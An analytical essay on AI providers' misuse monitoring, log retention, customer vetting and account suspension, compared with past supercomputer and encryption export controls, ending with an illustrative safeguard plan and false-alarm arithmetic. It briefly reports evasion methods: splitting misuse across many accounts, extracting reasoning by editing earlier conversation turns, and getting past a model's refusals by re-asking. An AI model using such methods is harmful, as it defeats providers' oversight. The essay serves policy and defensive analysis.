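A developer can judge each request as it arrives, or store requests and look for patterns among them. Storage matters because someone can divide a harmful project into steps that look innocent separately, then spread them over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each exchange and then discarding it is not enough to detect the most sophisticated misuse.

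By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and replies. Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't accept this for confidential material. Developers have therefore promised some customers "zero data retention", which means the provider does not keep their prompts or replies after processing them.

Anthropic withdrew that option for its strongest models when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the new 30-day minimum for data retention overrode existing agreements. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic was already keeping their conversations.

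In August, OpenAI conceded in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its checks for zero-retention customers looked at each interaction separately, although some serious risks might be visible only across several. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions. The system sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Customers who use it with zero retention must set up storage that they control.

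*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic softened its own rule two weeks later, after pressure from business customers. Its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software searches recent traffic for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer. The customer's staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

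Warning the customer about misuse should work well when, for example, a bank has a dishonest employee or a stolen key, because the bank would want to know. But if the customer's own management is behind the misuse, the warning goes to the people responsible.

Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, a temporary exception, described in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, lets eligible customers use the Fable models for internal work with zero retention. Automated checks still apply to each of their requests, but by Anthropic's own argument, those checks cannot catch misuse spread over many sessions.

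The exception also covers the cybersecurity programme, so some organisations can have both looser safeguards and no stored logs. These are probably well-known companies with little reason to attack anyone, but Anthropic says it has already seen criminals steal business customers' credentials, and that these thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It may then keep the content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. But it has to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which would also alert a customer who is misusing the model.

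Google's rules depend on the contract and the model. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* states that Google may store suspicious prompts to its ordinary models for up to 90 days and let authorised employees assess them. Customers with a Master Agreement, rather than the online terms, are exempt by default. For Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), Google may log prompts and replies for 30 days inside the customer's own environment, but its staff do not review the logs of Master Agreement customers.

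When Google resells the strongest Claude and GPT models, it logs all prompts and replies for up to 30 days unless the developer has approved an exemption. So a large company on Google's cloud can face more logging when it uses these models than when it uses most of Google's own.

### Suspensions and reports to authorities

All three companies can cut off a customer without asking a court or regulator. Google may first ask for an explanation, and can suspend or terminate access if the abuse is severe or continues. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw cybersecurity access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Users who think Anthropic has wrongly banned them can appeal, but only to the company's own safeguards team.

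American law requires AI providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI therefore keeps suspect images for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's biology terms require customers to report misuse to OpenAI, but do not commit OpenAI to tell the government about attempts to make a weapon. Anthropic promised the Commerce Department that it would report malicious activity, as part of the agreement that ended the June controls.

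### Distillation by Chinese AI companies

The clearest test of these rules so far involves distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges concentrated on Claude's strongest areas, such as programming and using software tools.

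The distillers gained access through resellers, which ran large networks of fraudulent accounts across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed one account, the network opened another.

The figures average out to roughly 700 exchanges per account. An AI agent can produce hundreds in one long task, so many of the accounts may have looked like a busy programmer's. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. It noticed shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. This supports the company's argument for keeping logs, since none of these patterns is visible in a single request.

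The ban on Chinese-owned customers did not keep these companies out. Anthropic has not disclosed when any of the campaigns began, so it is unclear how long they ran before it noticed. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way, before MiniMax released the model it was training. By then MiniMax had collected a great many answers, which Anthropic could not take back by banning it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

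Anthropic responded by strengthening checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which the distillers had exploited most. It also began sharing technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Distillers had extracted the model's reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation while preserving the record of that reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from doing this, but existing accounts, including any held by distillers, still could at first.

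Anthropic says it traced some requests to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This is stronger evidence than internet addresses alone, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records.

Anthropic also claimed that the rapid progress of these laboratories depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and used this to argue for export controls on chips. Its figures do not establish that claim, because they count exchanges, and Anthropic published no measurement of how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models.

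### Other misuse that developers have detected

Information about hacking and fraud is less precise. When Anthropic announced its new log system, it reported "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" of AI models over the previous few months. The cases ranged from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some involving AI agents that carried out destructive actions on their own. Anthropic did not disclose how many cases there were, how long any had lasted or how many had succeeded. Google's *How AI Can Reverse the Defender's Dilemma* lists a February 2026 report by Google's security researchers that covers both distillation and attackers' use of AI.

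Fast detection matters more in these cases than in distillation, because copying a model takes a huge number of requests, which gives the developer many chances to notice. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over AISI's simulated network, so a developer that reviewed its logs a week after a similar real attack would be too late to stop it. Checks on each request would have to block the attack, or automated monitoring would have to raise the alarm within hours.

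### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read the published terms and see what the public models refuse. Independent testers can also try to break the safeguards. Anthropic had two outside organisations test the safeguards on Fable 5.1 and had the security company Gray Swan run automated tests. It reported no evidence of a critical bypass.

An AI developer writes its own access rules, reads the logs and earns revenue from the accounts it might have to close. Outsiders cannot see how many suspicious accounts it has found or missed, whether its staff investigate the software's warnings, or whether it treats large customers more leniently than small ones.

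This conflict of interest is weaker for distillation, because a company that copies Claude is also a competitor. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to look for these accounts, but the campaigns still reached 16 million exchanges. A developer has less commercial reason to look for paying customers who misuse its model for hacking, because they do it less direct harm.

The dispute over logs shows how commercial pressure can affect a safeguard. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention as a security measure in June and made exceptions less than three months later, after customers objected and its main competitor had announced an alternative. The new system may detect misuse just as well, but Anthropic allowed the exceptions before it was ready. The company does not always put commercial interests first, however, and accepted a large loss of revenue when it excluded Chinese-owned customers.

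### Privacy, refusals and excluded countries

Identity checks create a privacy risk. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* points out that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy allows it to collect facial geometry templates, which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. Users have also pointed to an earlier reported exposure of ID images involving Persona. Anthropic says it uses the data only to verify identity, does not train models on it and does not copy the images to its own systems, but users still have to trust Persona to keep the images safe.

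Researchers complain that the safeguards stop legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that they cause "high friction" for some scientists, but says it puts safety first when research could also be used for harm. Anthropic has tried to make its safeguards more precise. It reports that its biology filters now interrupt harmless questions about basic biology and medicine 85% less often than at Fable 5's launch. Programmers using Fable 5.1 can expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards, partly because Anthropic now lets the model look for software flaws.

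Vetting can also turn away qualified people. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described passing the identity check and still being told that the account might be ineligible. Support staff said they could not escalate the case. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. This is one user's account and may describe a software fault, but rejected applicants have no independent body to appeal to. Anthropic lets its applicants reapply after seven days.

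People in barred countries have no such option. AI Insight Log's *Claude Now Requires Passport or ID Verification* raised concerns about users without overseas documents. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries, but a valid passport does not help someone in a place it refuses to serve. Anthropic argues that governments can compel companies to cooperate. That is a reasonable ground for excluding a technology firm, and the distillation campaigns give it some support, but it is a weaker reason to exclude a student with no access to anything a government would want. The ban also most affects the people who obey it, since the AI companies it was meant to stop got access through resellers.

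Some trusted access schemes exclude people in friendly countries too. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind plan for academic laboratories is open only to American universities. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations while it discussed wider access with the US government.

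## What carries over from supercomputers to hosted models

AI developers that vet customers, keep logs and close accounts use much the same safeguards that the US government once wrote into computer licences. The table below compares eight of these safeguards and draws on all ten cases: the university supercomputers, the two Crays for India, the performance threshold, the standard safeguard plan, the logs at China's weather service, the checks after shipment, remote use at the weapons laboratories and in the cloud, rented AI chips, the June 2026 order, and the developers' own rules.

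| Safeguard | Who was responsible | Did they carry it out? | Nearest equivalent for a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of access | Commerce Department | Yes for exported computers. For the weapons laboratories and the cloud, it was long unclear whether remote use was an export | What an account can get the model to do |
| Threshold | President and Commerce Department | Yes, but it rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. Rented AI chips now have a new one | Score on a test of dangerous capability |
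| Vetting of users | Buyer's staff, and US officials before a licensed sale | Strictly at India's weather centre. In June 2026 Anthropic could not check nationality and shut everyone out | Identity and business checks for trusted access |
| Approval of uses | BIS for the purpose, buyer's staff for each program | India's weather centre reportedly turned away missile work. Little evidence elsewhere | A stated purpose, and classifiers that judge each request |
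| Logs | Buyer, or the university centres under the 1985 proposal | Yes at China's weather service. Mostly unknown elsewhere | Stored prompts and replies, often for 30 days |
| Review of logs | Buyer's staff, sometimes the seller's | An IBM employee did it in Beijing. Commerce did none by 1998 | Automated searches across accounts, then investigation by staff |
| Inspection | US government, if the host country agreed | Officials visited 27% of computers in the first year of compulsory checks, and confirmed location, not use | Outside tests of the safeguards, but no known routine audit of the logs |
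| Penalty | Commerce and Justice Departments | Fines for shipments and paperwork. No known fine for running a forbidden program | Loss of the account, or for the provider an order like that of June 2026 |

Officials and companies usually completed the steps required before a computer could ship, such as setting a threshold and having the buyer sign the plan. After delivery, little forced anyone to act, so the remaining safeguards depended on someone with the time, skill and motive to carry them out. The best-documented review of logs, which The Next Platform reported from Beijing, depended on an IBM employee who was already there. The provider of a hosted model, by contrast, supplies it again with every request, and can repeat a check for as long as the customer uses the model.

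The provider is also in a better position to monitor use than the buyer's staff were. Under the standard plan, the staff inspected their own employer's programs, which made the plan weak against a dishonest institution. A model provider inspects the work of outside customers, and although it wants to keep their business, it has no part in their attacks. Some of this advantage is lost when customers store the logs and investigate the warnings themselves, as Anthropic's system for large companies allows.

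The old definition of computational access works badly for models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's exemption for "transactional data", meant for people such as bank clerks, could, if read literally, cover someone typing a request to a hosted model. But a few lines of text can make a model write an attack program, and a model working as an agent can also run it. A definition for hosted models has to specify which tasks the model will carry out for an account, and with which tools.

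A threshold for models can measure the danger more directly than MTOPS did. In a July 1999 fact sheet on the BIS website, the White House reported that the national security agencies had found "no definitive line" between levels of computing power. It also expected that computers as fast as the "high performance" machines of 1995 would soon be on sale in the tens of thousands. A test on a simulated network measures whether a model can take the network over, which is something officials care about. Such tests also become outdated, as AISI's hardest range did.

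### Why access is easier to control than hardware

Egan and Heim make the general case for controlling digital access. They point out that a provider can measure use and cut customers off, and they stress its flexibility to apply a rule only to the heaviest users and to change the rule when the risks change. By contrast, an exporter can't take back a chip, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large system without the US government knowing.

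Egan and Heim's argument about rented chips is stronger for hosted models. They concede that cloud companies struggle to verify what their customers are computing, and that some design their services so that they can't look. A model provider, by contrast, normally handles each request as readable text. It also holds the original logs, so a foreign administrator can't delete an entry before anyone collects it. And it can already cut off access, a power that engineers in 1994 hoped to build into exported computers with software that the manufacturer would have to keep renewing or the machine would stop.

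But a provider may have this power and not use it. Egan and Heim modeled their scheme on banking, where American regulators did not enforce the rules on reporting transactions from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was low. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

No supercomputer buyer is known to have paid a comparable penalty for neglecting its logs, so a computer centre that ignored its safeguard plan had no precedent to worry about. AI developers are in a similar position today, because nobody fines them for failing to read their own warnings.

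Banking also shows how customers adapt to reporting rules. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some people split their money between accounts or days to stay below the limit. Egan and Heim expected AI customers to divide large computing projects in the same way. They wanted providers to share information with each other, but warned that American competition law might restrict this. The distillation networks have already shown that a determined customer can use many hosted-model accounts at once.

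### Where the comparison breaks down

China's weather service had 578 accounts on its IBM computers, few enough for one specialist to sort the logs by user. A popular hosted model has millions of users, so software has to review nearly all the logs. At that scale, an error rate that would cause no trouble with 578 accounts can produce more false alarms than a company can investigate.

Harmful and defensive requests can also be identical. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that in the institute's tests the model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender deciding how urgently to install an update might ask for the same thing. A missile calculation was at least out of place on a weather computer,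 but with these requests the provider can tell misuse from defence only if it knows who is asking and whose software is at risk. That is a good reason to vet people who want this kind of help.

Customers also keep the answers they have already received. When Anthropic bans a company that has been distilling Claude, it stops further copying but cannot take back what the company has collected. Supercomputer users kept their results too, but each simulation answered a particular question, whereas millions of answers from a model can help train a competing model that its owner can run without supervision. Likewise, someone who has obtained a working attack program no longer needs the account that produced it. The ability to cut off access immediately is therefore valuable only if the provider notices the misuse in time.

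### The encryption precedent

Some critics think export controls on AI will fail however well the government designs them. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the United States cannot use export controls to stop the spread of frontier AI. The history of encryption is the strongest precedent for this view.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how the National Security Agency dominated American cryptography until the 1970s, when the most advanced techniques were still secret. University researchers then began publishing strong methods of their own, but the government kept restricting encryption exports. In the mid-1990s, American companies could generally export web browsers only with 40-bit encryption keys, though they could sell browsers with 128-bit keys at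 home.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez took eight days to find one by trying possible values on ordinary workstations and a few larger machines. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same search for a 128-bit key would have taken about 300 million billion billion times as long. Foreigners who wanted stronger protection could already download PGP, an encryption program that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991. In January 2000 the US government dropped most of its export restrictions on ordinary commercial encryption products.

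Export controls on encryption failed to keep strong encryption from determined foreigners, and they left many ordinary customers with weak protection. Controls on AI could repeat both mistakes, because a skilled attacker can download an open-weight model instead, while a foreign hospital may be refused the hosted model that would find the flaws in its network.

But the PGP precedent fits published weights much better than hosted access. PGP ran on the user's own computer and needed nothing more from Zimmermann, whereas the customer of a hosted model needs the provider for every answer. A competent programmer could rebuild an encryption method from a published description, but reproducing a leading AI model takes enormous computing power, a great deal of data and skills that few companies have. By the 1990s the government was trying to contain knowledge that was already public. The strongest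 hosted models are not yet public, so restricting them can still have some effect, at least for a while.

It is less clear how well the West's Cold War controls on hardware worked. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on the lessons of CoCom, concludes that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, but ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as success, since a control that lets some technology through can still leave an opponent years behind.

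*Hard Then, Harder Now* also warns that the range of controlled products grows over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages partners to defect. This warning is useful for AI developers because a provider that restricts only a few clearly dangerous abilities needs fewer reviewers and turns away fewer legitimate customers than one that restricts everything related to those abilities.

### Open-weight models as foreign availability

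Open-weight models raise the old question of foreign availability. They clearly meet the legal test's condition that buyers face no restrictions. They also largely meet the quantity condition, because anyone can copy the files, though running a large model still takes expensive or rented hardware. The dispute is about quality, which researchers usually express as how many months open models trail closed ones.

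In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

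Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. In October, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. Across all abilities, it found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. A developer can tune a model to a public test, even by accident, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

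On this evidence, controls on the strongest hosted models still have some use, but open-weight models limit how long that will last. If AISI's lag of four to seven months also applied to the models that solved its hardest range, anyone could download an equivalent by about the middle of 2027. This date is a rough guide at best, given AISI's warning about such forecasts.

Open models can also be cheaper for an attacker to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times.

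AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools that lack safeguards. A restriction that shuts out defenders, as the June 2026 order did, wastes this time.

Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. A critic in the article replied that attackers adapt faster because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Next Web also reports that the White House's voluntary framework does not appear to cover open-weight models. If so, the government reviews some closed models before release but not the open-weight ones that follow a few months later.

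### An illustrative safeguard plan

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) expects people to get around any single control. It recommends using several together, including limits on computing power, checks on cloud customers, and restrictions on which queries a model will run, at what scale and for whom. The plan below illustrates how the query restrictions might work, assuming a hosted model that can break into well-defended networks without human help. It does not describe any company's rules.

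| | Public access | Defender access | Tester access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Anyone with an account | People and organisations responsible for software or networks | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks |
| What the model will do | Explain and repair code, but not build attacks | Also find flaws in declared systems and confirm that they are real | Also build attacks and run them on declared targets |
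| Evidence required | Working payment method | Identity document, and proof of responsibility for the system | Company registration, directors and owners, named users, and permission from the owner of every target |
| Full text of requests and replies | Provider keeps it for 30 days | Provider keeps it for 180 days | Provider keeps it for 180 days |
| Other log fields | Provider keeps them for two years | Provider keeps them for two years | Provider keeps them for two years |

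The tiers follow a precedent in the computer rules, which let the Department of Commerce ask for more from remote sites whose users could run any program. The company details for tester access come from Egan and Heim's list of possible evidence, which includes every owner with a stake of at least 25%.

Permission from the target's owner is the most useful evidence. A hostile intelligence service could meet the other requirements, but it would struggle to get a bank's security department to confirm that the bank had ordered a test. The provider must contact the bank directly, because the applicant could forge a letter.

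For each request, the provider records:

- the account, the person using it and the network address
- the time, the model version and the tier of access
- the request, the reply and any commands the model issued
- the number of the authorised job, for defenders and testers
- any warning from the software, and what a reviewer decided.

The reviewer at China's weather service had to infer a program's purpose from its name, user and running time. With a job number, software can instead compare the model's target with the targets the customer has permission to attack. A dishonest customer could still disguise a bank's network as a test system in the text it sends, so the provider routes the model's attacks in the tester tier through its own gateway, which connects only to approved addresses.

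An outside auditor visits every three months, so the provider has to keep the full text from the two vetted tiers for longer than that. If it kept only 30 days of text, the auditor could read only the last third of each quarter. The standard safeguard plan had a similar weakness, because buyers could delete programs before an inspection. Long storage increases the risk of theft, since the records will contain confidential code and unrepaired flaws. The provider therefore encrypts the text and records each time an employee or auditor opens it.

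In the illustrative plan, a government office chooses the auditor, and the provider pays. The auditor reads a sample of logs and plants disguised misuse among the real requests to measure how much of it the provider misses. A partial precedent for this outside audit is the January 2026 set of conditions for AI chips bound for China, which requires tests by an outside laboratory (Federal Register, 2026).

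Suppose the auditor plants 60 attempts and the provider catches them all. If the provider normally missed 5% of such attempts, it would have about a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of catching all 60. The auditor can then be fairly confident that the provider misses fewer than 5%, at least of the disguises the auditor thought of. Nobody had such a figure for the reviews in Beijing.

A customer that breaks the conditions loses access, and the provider reports serious cases to the government within 24 hours. The provider pays a fine if the auditor finds that it ignored its own warnings. The fine is meant to affect other providers the way the Bank of Boston's penalty affected other banks.

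The Tier 3 computer threshold stayed the same from January 1996 to July 1999, while ordinary processors came close to the lower limit. To keep its restrictions from becoming similarly outdated, the whole plan expires after six months unless the government and the provider renew it. At each renewal, testers run the same hacking tests on the best open-weight model. If that model does as well as the hosted one, most of the restrictions end, because they would burden defenders without keeping much from a skilled attacker. Some checks might still be worth keeping against people who can open an account but could not set up their own model.

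### The arithmetic of monitoring

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and 100 of them belong to people who misuse the model. Its software flags 99% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags:

- 0.99 × 100 = 99 misusers
- 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000 innocent customers.

Only 9% of the flagged accounts belong to misusers, even though the software correctly clears 99.9% of innocent customers. If the provider closed every flagged account automatically, it would ban about ten innocent customers for each misuser. If its staff spent four hours on each flagged account instead, they would need about 4,400 hours, which is more than two years of work for one person.

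Now suppose the provider offers the dangerous abilities only to 5,000 vetted accounts, and five of them belong to misusers. That is ten times the rate among the public, on the theory that stronger access attracts more determined people and vetting misses some of them. With the same software, the provider flags about five misusers and five innocent customers. One person could investigate all ten in a week.

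The workload falls mainly because there are 200 times fewer accounts. The share of flagged accounts that belong to misusers rises to half only because misusers are assumed to be more common than among the public. If vetting let through one misuser, about one alarm in six would be real. If misusers were as rare as among the public, the share would be 9% again. Better vetting therefore makes a larger share of the alarms false, but it leaves few enough for a person to examine each one properly.

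These figures cover one round of monitoring. If the software assessed every account afresh each day with the same error rate, it would raise about 30,000 false alarms a month among the public and 150 among the vetted accounts.

The software would probably also make more mistakes with vetted customers, because building attacks is part of testers' work. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that it wrongly flags 5% of these customers.

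| | 1,000,000 public accounts | 5,000 vetted accounts | 5,000 vetted accounts, more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers (assumed) | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Innocent accounts wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Misusers flagged | 99 | 5 | 5 |
| Innocent customers flagged | 1,000 | 5 | 250 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are guilty | 9% | 50% | 2% |

A reviewer can dismiss many of the 250 false alarms about vetted users in minutes by checking the job number and the target owner's permission. An ordinary account has no such record, so the reviewer has to guess why its owner wanted an attack program. Vetting therefore makes alarms easier to check, even though monitoring seems to be less accurate for vetted users than it was for the public.
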